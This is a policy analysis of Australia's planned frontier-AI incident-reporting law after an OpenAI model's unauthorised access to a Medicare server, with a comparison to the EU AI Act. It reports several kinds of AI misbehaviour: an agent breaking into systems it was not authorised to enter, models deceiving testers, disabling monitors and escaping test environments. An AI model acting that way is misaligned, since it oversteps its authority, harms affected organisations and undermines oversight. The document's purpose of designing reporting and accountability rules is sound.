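One report would not currently satisfy all these duties. The Department of Home Affairs says it will not pass on a SOCI report to meet an entity's obligations to other regulators, and ASD needs the entity's consent to share the report with the department. The Single Reporting Portal on ASD's website could also serve as a common starting point for reporting AI incidents, but the company would still face several definitions and deadlines.

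Limited Use protection restricts how government may use information about a cyber incident, but it does not cover reports made to comply with the SOCI Act. A company might therefore prefer to disclose the same facts in another way if the law gave it a choice.

Some duplication is reasonable, since ASD needs technical details to stop an attack while the Information Commissioner needs to know who could be harmed. It is harder to justify in the first hours, when the same few engineers may be containing the model and supplying the facts for every form. The bill could reduce the burden by letting developers submit a copy of a SOCI report as the first notice and add the facts about the model later. If it doesn't, CPS 234 may add more paperwork. A bank that develops its own advanced model and reports an information security incident to the new regulator would also have to notify APRA, simply because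 it had told another regulator.

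## Which companies and which incidents would be covered?

The government has not published a legal definition of a frontier AI company or of a reportable incident. It has described the companies in a single phrase, and the rapid review named some events that a reporting duty might include. It is unclear whether even the June access, which led to the package, would be covered. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether it would have breached the proposed laws, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

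### Frontier AI companies

The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would qualify on any reading. The definition is less clear for companies slightly behind them, because the ranking of models changes every few months. A developer that led the field last year may still have millions of customers using a model that rivals have since overtaken. The bill will have to specify whether such a company is still covered.

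Lawmakers in the EU and California dealt with this problem by setting a threshold for the computation used to train a model. Companies can check in advance whether a model will exceed it. But the threshold dates quickly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a model just under it can be as capable as one above it. Parliament could instead let a minister or the regulator name the companies covered. That is practical when there are so few of them, though a new developer might operate for months before anyone added it to the list.

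The duty might also extend to companies that use frontier models they did not build. Telecompaper says the framework applies to companies "developing and operating" such models. An insurer that handles claims with an agent based on OpenAI's model operates a frontier model but did not develop it. A strict reading, which requires a company to do both, would exclude the insurer, even though its staff may be the first to see the agent misbehave.

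Incidents are harder to cover when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as some do. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and another company can train it further and remove its safeguards. The original developer would usually be unable to tell what the altered version did, so a duty that applied only to original developers would produce no report.

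Press reports agree that a company must have some connection with Australia, but they word it differently. Xinhua refers to all frontier AI companies "operating in Australia", The Straits Times to companies "when operating in Australia", and EconoTimes to companies "seeking to operate" there. Journalists chose some of this wording, so the differences may mean little, but a drafter would have to decide which connection the law requires. A law that applied to any company doing business in Australia could require reports about all of that company's models, wherever they run. If the law applied only to what the company does in Australia, the company might argue that a model running on overseas servers is exempt, even when the model enters an Australian website. "Seeking to operate" suggests a condition of entry to the market.

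A developer with no Australian business would be hard to regulate under any of these versions, although its agents can visit Australian websites as easily as OpenAI's did.

### The September consultation

In July the law firm Lander & Rogers could name only two subjects that the Australian AI Standards would definitely cover: AI data centres and the use of Australian copyright material to train models. PM&C's September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), kept much of this emphasis. PM&C asked for views on requirements for large data centres, covering energy, water, costs to consumers, engagement with local communities, and skills. It also asked about conditions for AI training, covering local research and skills, support for writers, musicians, artists and journalists, and security and safety.

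PM&C placed security and safety under the heading "Conditions for AI training". This suggests, but does not prove, that the proposed duty to report "rogue AI" incidents would cover only companies that train models in Australia, rather than every company whose models Australians use. A government can enforce such a condition fairly easily, because companies need official approval to build large training sites. The parliamentary committee used the same bargaining power in its October letter. According to Xinhua, it wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

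A duty limited to companies training AI in Australia may apply to hardly anyone. In September, the government was still trying to attract frontier AI training to Australia as a "matter of urgency" (Information Age, *'Matter of urgency'*, 2026). Such a duty would probably have missed the Medicare incident too, since there is no sign that OpenAI was training the model in Australia.

The November announcement is wider because it covers frontier AI companies operating in Australia whether or not they train models there. The Medicare incident became public between the two documents and probably contributed to the change.

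The word "rogue" also suggests a narrower range of incidents than some of the later descriptions do. It normally refers to a model that acts outside its developer's control, as OpenAI's did in June, not to one that thieves have copied or one that obeys a customer with bad intentions.

It is less clear which incidents respondents to the consultation wanted companies to report. OpenAI's position is partly clear because Kwon supported mandatory reporting of "similar incidents", in Xinhua's paraphrase. Taken literally, that phrase covers intrusions by a company's own models but not theft or misuse, though Kwon may not have meant it so precisely.

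Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, raised incident reporting in April, before the Medicare incident. Its submission, *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), was to a different consultation, on the government's powers to give directions under the SOCI Act. Incident reporting is relevant to those powers because a minister can hardly order a company to deal with an AI threat that nobody has told the government about.

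### Events named by the rapid review

Recommendation 3 gives the clearest official indication of which incidents the duty might cover. The reviewers asked the government to consider mandatory safety reporting with deadlines, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents".

These two categories overlap, but either can occur without the other. The Medicare incident belongs to both, because the model did something OpenAI had not authorised and broke into a server in the process. A model that deceives its testers about its abilities is misaligned, even if it never breaks into a computer system. An agent that attacks a hospital's computers on a criminal's orders causes a cyber incident while following its user's instructions.

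The phrase "including but not limited to" lets the government add other events. The reviewers' general term, "AI safety reporting", could also cover things other than incidents, such as worrying test results. Some press summaries have changed the scope further. Xinhua omitted "agentic" and wrote "misaligned behavior or cyber incidents", which would include an ordinary attack on an AI company by human hackers.

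In Recommendation 4, the reviewers asked the government to explore ways to support timely reporting of AI cyber incidents, safety incidents and near misses by developers "and others". Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI has added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it is not supposed to, according to Xinhua. If staff stopped a run before the model did any damage, that would be a near miss, though Kwon did not describe it as one.

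Recommendation 3 contains the compulsory scheme, while Recommendation 4 concerns support and protection for people who disclose, so the reviewers may have wanted near-miss reports to be voluntary. The government could still make them compulsory, because the list in Recommendation 3 is open-ended.

In the terms of reference, PM&C asked only about "cyber-related" AI safety incidents. The reviewers' Recommendation 3 has no such limit. Under it, the government could also require reports of safety incidents with no cyber element, such as a model giving someone workable instructions for making a biological weapon.

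Neither recommendation mentions vulnerabilities that AI has identified, although the terms of reference included them. There are good reasons to handle these separately. A model doing authorised security research may find hundreds of software flaws without anything having gone wrong, and the software's maker usually needs to know before a regulator does. A government register of unrepaired flaws would also attract hackers.

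PM&C also asked the reviewers to consider reporting thresholds, but Recommendations 3 and 4 do not set any. "Misaligned behaviour" particularly needs a threshold, because models depart from their developers' intentions all the time in small ways, such as inventing a reference or ignoring a formatting instruction. A regulator would learn little from a notice about each of these.

### Actual harm and dangerous conduct

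The most important choice is whether an event must have harmed someone to be reportable. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. Companies can usually recognise harm, and this definition gives the regulator a manageable number of reports about events that plainly matter.

If the law covered only incidents that caused injury, financial loss or exposure of personal information, OpenAI could have decided that it did not have to report the Medicare incident, which prompted the law. Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy, the Guardian reported, but added that "in other areas there might be more serious implications".

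Parliament could avoid this result without including every near miss. It could make unauthorised entry into someone else's system reportable in itself, much as the SOCI Act already does for critical infrastructure.

A wider definition would also cover dangerous conduct that affects nobody outside the company. One example is a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June, which covers serious safety failures, cybersecurity breaches and other high-risk incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). A news summary, *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents*, adds that companies would have to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards. An attempt could therefore be reportable even if it failed.

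Such events can be valuable warnings, but they are harder to identify. If a model deletes a log file during a long task, it may have been clearing disk space or removing evidence of something it was not allowed to do. Engineers can disagree about which it was even after days of study, and a company that wants to avoid a report can choose the innocent explanation. A definition based on observable actions, such as disabling a monitor or reaching a forbidden network, would leave less room for argument than one based on what the model was trying to do.

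### Models that companies have not released

A reporting duty that covered only released models would exclude the Medicare incident, which involved an internal model. Models under development may also be riskier, because they can be more capable than any model on sale and may lack the safeguards added before release.

The planned duty to keep security controls applies at every stage of development and deployment, so ministers clearly mean to regulate some internal work. They have not said that incident notification would also apply at every stage. It would be strange to require controls on an unreleased model but no notice when those controls fail, but the bill would need to state explicitly that such failures must be reported.

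The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered a similar problem in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The report discusses controls on training and internal deployment separately from mandatory incident reporting, and treats both as gaps in British regulation. Neither would fully replace the other, because the controls may fail without anyone in government hearing of it, and a reporting rule does nothing to contain a model.

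AI companies have a reasonable objection to reporting everything that internal models do. Their testers try to make models misbehave so that they can find faults before release. A company that had to notify the government each time a model misbehaved in a test might run fewer tests, or easier ones. The law could exempt misbehaviour that testers set out to provoke, if it stayed inside the test environment. The exemption should end once the model gets out, because the testers no longer control the experiment.

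### Events outside Australia

Most of the organisations that OpenAI warned about its misaligned agents were outside Australia. If the law covered only events that touch Australia, the government would receive a few directly relevant reports. But an AI company would have to work out which affected systems were Australian before it knew whether it had to report. That is easy when the system has a government address, but harder when it is a small Australian company's database on a rented server in Singapore.

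This kind of limit would also exclude useful warnings, such as news of the July incident involving Hugging Face. If Australian officials had received notice, they could have asked OpenAI whether its models had entered any Australian systems. They might not have thought to ask, and OpenAI didn't know the answer in July, but the officials would have had a reason to check their own websites.

Requiring companies to report every event worldwide has drawbacks too. A foreign company or government that has been attacked may not want the Australian government to know the details, and a developer may face conflicting confidentiality rules in its home country. The regulator could also receive many notices it can't act on. A workable compromise would require reports of foreign events only if they involve a model that Australians can use, or a failure that could recur in Australia. In the second case,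 the company could leave out the victim's name.

### Incidents and risks

The planned package has a separate duty to identify and manage serious risks. This duty applies continuously, whereas a company has to report an incident after it happens.

A company's tests might show that a new model is much better than the last one at breaking into computer networks. That is a serious risk, and the company should restrict access or add safeguards, but no incident has occurred. If the model then uses this ability on someone else's server, the company has an incident to report.

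A company can meet its duty to manage risk but break its duty to report, for example by taking every reasonable precaution and then concealing an incident that happens anyway. It can also ignore an obvious danger and report the resulting incident within the hour, but the prompt report would not excuse the earlier neglect. The reviewers' idea of a "failure to prevent" offence, for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct, therefore belongs with risk management.

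The boundary is less clear if the law makes a risk reportable in itself. The US bill would do this by requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities, according to *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents*. Australia's banking regulator has a comparable rule for serious security weaknesses. There is a case for telling the government about a dangerous new capability before anyone uses it. But the information could also come through independent evaluation or published safety frameworks, both of which are in the Australian package. If it came through incident reports, the regulator would have to separate warnings about a model's capabilities from urgent notices about things a model had already done.

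### Three hypothetical cases

The effect of these choices is easiest to see by applying two hypothetical definitions to particular cases. The government has not proposed either one. Under the narrow definition, a company must report only if its model, acting without authorisation, enters someone else's system or harms someone. The broad definition adds near misses, security breaches at the company and serious misuse by customers, wherever they happen.

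| Case | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| A test model leaves its test environment and harms nobody | Not reportable | Reportable as a near miss |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Not reportable | Reportable as a security breach |
| A customer uses a released model to break into a clinic | Unclear | Reportable if the company knows of it |

A company gives an unreleased model a set of security puzzles in a closed environment. The model finds a flaw in the environment, connects to the internet and reads several public web pages. An automatic monitor ends the run after four minutes. The model did not enter anyone's private system, so the narrow definition does not apply. If one of those pages had been behind a password and the model had got past it, the company would have had to report the incident.

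The containment failure is the same in both versions, and the difference is mostly luck. A report could help other developers with similar test environments if the regulator passed on a warning. This is a good argument for covering escapes, but a weaker one for covering attempts that the environment blocks, which may be very common. The law could let companies describe blocked attempts in periodic summaries.

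If thieves broke into a company's overseas data centre and copied the weights of its best model, they could run it without the company's safeguards or monitoring, and the company could not get the copy back. The theft involves no misaligned behaviour by the model, and it is an agentic cyber incident only if the thieves used an AI agent. Recommendation 3 would allow the government to include the theft, but only because it includes the words "not limited to".

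The phrase "AI security breaches", used in The Straits Times, would easily cover the theft. The US bill would too, since it reportedly lists unauthorised access to model weights. The narrow definition is weakest in this case because the harm may come months later and in any country, and until then the company and the thieves may be the only people who know about the theft. If the law required a report only once there was an Australian victim, most of the value of early reporting would be lost.

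In a hypothetical case, a customer in Brisbane tells a released model that a medical clinic has hired them to test its security. Acting on this false claim, the model breaks into the clinic's network and copies patient records, which the customer then sells. The incident harms an Australian victim, but it is unclear whether the narrow definition covers it, because the definition doesn't specify whose authorisation counts. The customer authorised the attack, but the developer's terms of use forbid it. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating whether authorisation must come from the developer, the user or the owner of the affected system.

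On a plain reading, this is an agentic cyber incident, since an AI system carried out the intrusion with some autonomy. The clinic would probably have to notify its patients and the Information Commissioner under the Privacy Act, so the authorities might hear of the breach even without a report from the developer. The developer could add how the customer deceived the model and whether other customers had used the same method.

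But the developer may not know that a breach occurred. It might see only a suspicious conversation, close the account and never learn whether the clinic was real. If companies had to report every suspicious conversation, they would file an enormous number of notices and expose a lot of their customers' private activity. It would be easier to justify requiring reports only when a company has good reason to believe that misuse caused or nearly caused serious harm, although some attacks would then go unreported.

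## How fast would companies have to report, to whom, and with what protections and penalties?

The government has not set a deadline. Ministers have promised that companies will have to notify it "rapidly", and the reviewers wrote "time-bound" in Recommendation 3, but neither has published a number of hours or days. On 20 November, EconoTimes still called the reporting duties "proposed".

"Time-bound" implies a fixed limit, whereas a law could require companies to report "rapidly" without giving a figure, much as the Privacy Act requires notice "as soon as practicable". To enforce the looser rule, a regulator would have to persuade a court that the company was too slow in the circumstances. OpenAI could have argued that a month was reasonable while it was still reviewing billions of past runs. A fixed limit would mostly prevent that argument, but some companies will wait until the deadline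 to report. The SOCI Act uses both approaches, requiring reports of the most serious incidents as soon as practicable and within 12 hours at the latest. The bill could do the same, and 12 or 72 hours would be natural starting points because Australian cyber law already uses them.

### When the clock starts

The event that triggers a reporting deadline can matter as much as the deadline's length. The table applies an illustrative 72-hour limit to the Medicare incident. OpenAI discovered the access around 11 August, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). It is unclear when OpenAI considered the incident confirmed, so the table uses the latest plausible date, the day it emailed Services Australia.

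| Trigger | Clock starts | Notice due | OpenAI's email of 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 19 June | 22 June | 80 days late |
| The developer's first suspicion | About 11 August | About 14 August | About 27 days late |
| Confirmation by the developer | 10 September at the latest | 13 September at the latest | Possibly on time |
| Confirmation by the affected agency | 15 September | 18 September | On time |

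If the reporting period had started at the event, OpenAI would have been in breach seven weeks before it knew there was anything to report. The same rule would also put a careful company in breach if its model had evaded good monitoring.

A short deadline can also fail if the clock starts too late. A 12-hour limit counted from confirmation might have let OpenAI wait until 10 September, whereas a 14-day limit counted from first suspicion would have expired around 25 August.

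First suspicion is therefore the most useful of these triggers, though it is hard to date. Software has to do most of the searching when a company reviews billions of runs. If a program flags a run on Monday and an engineer opens the flag on Friday, the company could date its suspicion from either day. The bill would need to specify whether suspicion starts when the program flags the run, when an engineer opens the flag or when a manager finds out. It could follow the Department of Home Affairs' guidance, under which a company is aware of an incident once its staff should have known about it.

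The threshold for suspicion also has to be set carefully, because automatic flags may be wrong most of the time, and a duty to report every one would make the few that matter hard to find. A threshold of "reasonable grounds to suspect", which the Privacy Act already uses, would give engineers time for a quick check but not for a month of investigation.

### A short notice first, then the details

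An early trigger works only if companies may report before they understand what happened. Staged reporting allows this by requiring a brief first notice within hours or a few days, and one or more fuller reports by later deadlines.

The first notice would identify the affected system, say roughly what the model did and whether it might still be doing it, and name a contact for the government. A second report, perhaps a week later, could add technical evidence and an estimate of the damage. A final report might explain the cause and what the company has changed. The government has not said whether it will adopt this approach.

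OpenAI's email shows how the division might work. In it, OpenAI explained that the model could run commands on the server through the portal's public interface without logging in. The company could probably have sent that explanation and the portal's address in August. Its assurance that it had found no evidence of access to patient records needed more work and could have followed later. Drafting is unlikely to have caused the delay, since OpenAI used AI to help write the email, according to a Guardian report cited by Bot Mutiny.

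An early notice would have helped because the weakness was still there. Services Australia's staff confirmed it on 15 September with help from their penetration testers, who look for flaws by attacking a system with permission. Anyone else who found it during the previous month could have used it too. The agency could have fixed the weakness without knowing why the model had misbehaved.

Staged reporting can cause problems besides the occasional false alarm. Companies may send a vague first notice to meet the deadline and then neglect to follow up, so the later reports need enforceable deadlines too. And if a company could be penalised for an honest mistake in its first notice, its lawyers would insist on confirming everything before sending it, which would delay the early warning the notice is meant to provide. Letting companies correct early errors without penalty, while punishing deliberate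 falsehoods, would avoid most of that delay.

### Who would receive the report

At least four bodies could plausibly receive incident reports. The new regulator would need them to enforce the law. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) can help an organisation remove an intruder and can warn others about the technique the intruder used. The AI Safety Institute is better placed to study why a model misbehaved. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, an official in the Home Affairs portfolio, brings agencies together during a major incident.

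The Institute and ASD answer to different ministers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) places the Institute in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, while ASD belongs to the Defence portfolio. The regulator's portfolio has not been announced. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* says the regulator will work alongside the Institute on technical oversight, but not which of them would receive the notice.

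PM&C had asked the reviewers for advice on reporting pathways and information sharing, but their recommendations on reporting (Recommendations 3 and 4) do not specify who should receive reports. According to Information Age, Albanese suggested that the full report was withheld for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it showed that the agencies overseeing cyber security were "among the best in the world at what they do". OpenAI's warning took nine days to reach the Coordinator and the Institute, which is hard to reconcile with that claim, although it may be true of the agencies' technical work.

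Naming a recipient in law would not be enough to ensure that reports are read quickly. Services Australia had a security operations centre with analysts on duty day and night, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked only once a day.

It would be simplest for companies to report to one body, probably ASD or the regulator, which would pass the notice to the others within a set time. ASD already has a portal, a hotline and experience with urgent technical reports, but it has less reason to be interested in a model that deceives its testers without attacking anything. A regulator would have a broader remit but would start with no staff.

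Finding those staff may be difficult. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who investigate serious AI incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society's members would benefit from such requirements, but the question is fair, because an agency can do little with a report it can't interpret.

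The announced duty also requires companies to notify only the Australian government. In the Medicare case the government was the victim, so one notice could have both reported the incident and warned the victim. If a model broke into a private clinic, the clinic would also need a quick warning. The bill could require either the developer or the agency that receives the report to warn the clinic.

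### What Limited Use protection does now

Limited Use protection restricts what the government may do with information about a cyber incident that an organisation volunteers to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) or the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Parliament created it in late 2024, through the Cyber Security Act and an amendment to the Intelligence Services Act, because companies under attack had become reluctant to share details that a regulator might later use against them.

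Suppose a retailer finds intruders in its network and calls ASD. ASD can use what it learns to help the retailer, warn other businesses and brief ministers. It can't pass the information to a regulator to help build a civil penalty case against the retailer. Lawyers also generally can't use the information as evidence against the retailer in court.

The protection is much narrower than immunity. A regulator can still use its own powers to investigate the incident and demand the same facts from the retailer, and customers can sue if they have evidence from elsewhere. The retailer must still make every report that other laws require. Police can also use the volunteered information to investigate a crime, even if prosecutors can't later use it in court as evidence against the retailer.

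A developer in OpenAI's position might get no protection at all. The rules are written for the organisation that an incident affects, and OpenAI would have been reporting its own model's intrusion into somebody else's server. It could perhaps argue that the incident affected it too, but a company would want more certainty before volunteering a damaging admission.

### What Recommendation 4 would add

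In Recommendation 4, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, the reviewers suggested protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections" for disclosures by AI developers and others. A rule like this could cover the developer as well as the victim, and could extend to near misses and to safety incidents with no cyber element, which the current rules were not designed for. The reviewers asked the government to explore options, so none of this is certain.

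"Others" might include cloud providers, outside researchers and the developer's own employees. An engineer who reports an incident against a manager's wishes is likely to fear being fired more than action by a regulator. That engineer would need protection from retaliation by the employer, and limits on how government uses the information would do little to help.

The recommendation also fits poorly with Recommendation 3, which contemplates compulsory reports, because Limited Use protection is meant to encourage voluntary disclosure. The law could protect only what a company volunteers, such as a near miss that falls below the legal threshold for reporting, or it could protect compulsory reports as well. Australia's Cyber Security Act is a precedent for the second option. It requires businesses to report ransomware payments but restricts how the government can use those reports against them.

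A legal duty to report can't easily make a company candid, because the company still decides how hard to look for incidents, how to describe them and whether a doubtful case meets the threshold. If prosecutors could use every report as evidence against the company, its lawyers would write each one as narrowly as possible. That is a reason to protect reports, even though there is a reasonable argument that a company shouldn't get protection for doing what the law already requires.

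If the protections are too broad, a careless company could promptly report one break-in after another and suffer no consequences. The usual compromise is to stop the regulator from using the report as evidence against the company, but let it penalise the company if it can prove the failure with other evidence. That is harder with AI incidents, because the developer often holds nearly all the evidence. The regulator would need powers to demand logs and interview staff, and the law would have to specify whether the regulator may use a protected report to decide what to demand.

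Parliament could also penalise concealment more harshly than the incident itself, which would give companies a reason to come forward without excusing the original carelessness. A company that reported a careless failure within a day might face a modest penalty or an order to improve its controls, but it would face a much larger fine if it hid the same failure for months.

### The promised penalties

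The government has not said how large the "significant penalties" that Albanese promised would be. Information Age reports that the penalties would apply to companies that breach their safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government rapidly. A company could therefore face a penalty for reporting an incident late, even if the incident did little damage.

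The size of a fine matters because frontier AI companies are so large. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubts that fines can work. "We've tried fining them, and we're not the only ones," he told the Guardian in November, according to Bot Mutiny, adding that it was "almost impossible to fine them enough".

Walsh is right about small fixed fines, such as the A$19,800 maximum for an unreported ransomware payment, but the argument is weaker against penalties that grow with the company. For serious breaches, the Privacy Act already allows courts to impose up to A$50 million or three times the benefit gained, whichever is greater. If they can't work out the benefit, they use 30% of adjusted turnover in place of the second figure. A similar formula in the AI legislation could produce a penalty large enough to matter to OpenAI, if the regulator was willing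 to seek it and could collect it from a company based in the United States.

Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, also expects most enforcement in practice to be through civil penalties. Santow told Dynamic Business that the idea was comparable to workplace safety law, in which unreasonable conduct draws a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. Under that model, a late report would normally be a civil matter.

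### The possible criminal offences

In Recommendation 8, the reviewers asked the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal law reform with the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and other agencies. They suggested two options, which the government could adopt separately or together.

One option is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". It is the closest to incident reporting, since it could cover a company that knowingly concealed an incident or falsified a report. An ordinary late notice probably would not count as "egregious", but the bill would have to define the threshold.

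The other is a standalone "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it developed behaved harmfully and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop that, even if it reported the incident within minutes. According to Dynamic Business, Australia would be the first country to legislate liability on those terms.

Australia has had a comparable offence for foreign bribery since September 2024. A company is guilty if an employee, contractor or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery. Prosecutors don't have to show that a director knew about the bribe. The AI offence would cover harmful conduct by a model instead of bribery by an associate. Bribery is already a crime with a settled definition, but Parliament would have to define "harmful conduct" by a model. It would also have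 to decide whether prosecutors must prove that the company's precautions were inadequate or the company must prove that they were reasonable.

Tony Burke, the Home Affairs minister, defended the idea by saying there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun fits a company that releases a model it knows to be dangerous, but it fits less well when the company tested the model properly and the model then did something new.

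Lawyers have focused on that second situation. Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer, said that no current offence covers harm that AI causes "without human intent or negligence", and questioned whether criminal law can hold companies accountable for behaviour that may be unpredictable (Taylor, 2026, *Humans or robots?*). Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomed the government's interest but told Dynamic Business that proving fault and working out whether a harm was foreseeable would be difficult.

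Foreseeability will probably become easier to prove. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, told Information Age that calling the Medicare access "misaligned" was "a bit disingenuous", because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. If she is right, developers should expect a model to try to get round a website's access controls. OpenAI might have called that a surprise in June, but neither it nor its competitors could plausibly do so after the incidents it found in July and August.

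### Walsh's case for prosecution

Walsh called in September for OpenAI to be prosecuted, arguing that its security was "woeful" for a trillion-dollar company and that it could easily have prevented the intrusions. Walsh argues that the solution could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet, and that a company that chooses to connect its agents has to supervise them. Walsh wants both AI companies and the people who run them to be criminally liable.

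This argument is strong on supervision, given how long OpenAI took to notice the break-in. Disconnecting the model from the internet would not have suited this task, because it was researching medical spending online, but OpenAI could have limited it to approved websites or watched it more closely.

The "failure to prevent" offence would only partly meet Walsh's demand. As the reviewers worded it, the offence would apply to companies. A court can't imprison a company and would normally fine it, a punishment Walsh considers inadequate. Singh expects the offence to reach "a company or individual", but Parliament would need to legislate expressly for personal liability. Personal liability would give executives a strong reason to invest in controls. It might also make them more cautious about what they put in an incident report, especially if the protection for reports didn't cover the people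 who signed them.

Businesses have said less about criminal liability. Kwon supported mandatory reporting but did not address criminal liability. In Dynamic Business, the software company SAP welcomed the package but mainly asked for more attention to the AI that ordinary organisations use.

### Will OpenAI be charged?

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident, according to the Guardian report cited by Bot Mutiny. In September, Albanese said "there will obviously be legal consequences", and a taskforce was to consider a law enforcement response. At the November press conference, Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

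Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, gave Information Age a likely explanation for the decision weeks before it became public. The most relevant federal offence is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. It requires a guilty state of mind, and an AI agent "has no legal personality", so a court can't convict the agent or treat it as having intended anything. Prosecutors would have to show that a person or the company had the required intention and knowledge, which would be very difficult if, as OpenAI maintains, nobody directed the model to enter the server. Hattie did not say whether anyone had committed an offence.

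A new law is unlikely to change the outcome for OpenAI, because Australian parliaments rarely make criminal offences retrospective. But it could greatly affect the next company in the same position. Under the "failure to prevent" offence, prosecutors could examine the company's precautions without finding an employee who meant the model to break in. Police might first learn where to look from the company's own incident report, and protection modelled closely on Limited Use would not stop them from following it up.

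## What must be reported under the EU AI Act, and how quickly?

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI companies to report serious incidents, usually within two to 15 days. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, and a separate duty in Article 73 applies to companies that supply AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment or policing.

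| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Recipient | The AI Office, part of the European Commission, and national authorities where appropriate | Usually the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |
| Time limit in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days |
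| Practical start | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 at the earliest |

Article 55 is much closer than Article 73 to the Australian plan, because it applies to frontier AI companies and makes them report to one central body. Article 73 works more like product safety law.

### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident once, in Article 3(49), as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads ..." one of four results (European Commission, *Article 3*, an online copy of the text). The table lists these results alongside their interpretation in the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The draft covers high-risk systems, so it is only indirect evidence of how officials would apply the definition to general-purpose models.

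| Result in Article 3(49) | Commission's draft interpretation |
|---|---|
| "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | Harm to health includes life-threatening illness, impairment of the body, a stay in hospital and serious psychological illness |
| "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | A disruption is irreversible if, for example, operators must rebuild physical infrastructure or cannot restore essential records |
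| "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | Only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale count |
| "serious harm to property or the environment" | Damage to property is serious if it stops the property serving its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price |

The definition mostly covers harm that has already occurred. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system can be an "incident or malfunctioning", but the provider must report it only if one of the four results follows, so a near miss does not qualify. The infringement of fundamental rights is a partial exception, because a company can break an anti-discrimination law without injuring anyone. The definition covers a much narrower range of events than the Australian reviewers suggested in Recommendation 3.

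The word "irreversible" excludes many serious events. Suppose an AI system shuts down a regional power network and engineers restore it a day later. The disruption is probably reversible, so it would not count as an infrastructure incident, but it would still be a serious incident if a patient on a ventilator died during the outage. If a provider does not know within two days whether the damage is permanent, under the draft it should still submit an initial report.

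Under the Commission's draft, the test for cause is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. A likely link is enough, and the cause can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system indirectly harms a patient when it wrongly analyses a medical image and a doctor relies on that analysis and chooses the wrong treatment.

This test is harder to apply when someone misuses a model. A hacker who used a chatbot to write attack code might have found similar code elsewhere. But the attack would probably have differed in timing or method, so the harm "in its concrete form" might still depend on the chatbot. The draft limits causation to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Developers would struggle to argue that hacking is unforeseeable, because they test their models for it.

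Article 3(49) also refers only to AI systems, whereas Article 55 regulates models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot with an interface and tools. The European Commission acknowledged this mismatch in its draft and pointed to a code of practice and separate guidelines to fill the gap. Uncertainty remains, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, an article on an incident OpenAI did not formally report, noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an event must be.

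### Which companies Article 55 covers

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their products. Under the Act, such a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

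The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Because companies plan their computing in advance, the deadline can fall before training has finished. A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computing used, but it has to supply the evidence and meet its obligations in the meantime, and promising safeguards doesn't exempt it from them.

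The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes. These powers partly solve the problem of a fixed threshold going out of date.

The Act covers companies outside the EU if they place their models on the EU market, and requires them to appoint a representative there. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from incident reporting. The Act excuses some open-source developers from certain paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk.

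Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, well before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers models still in research. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

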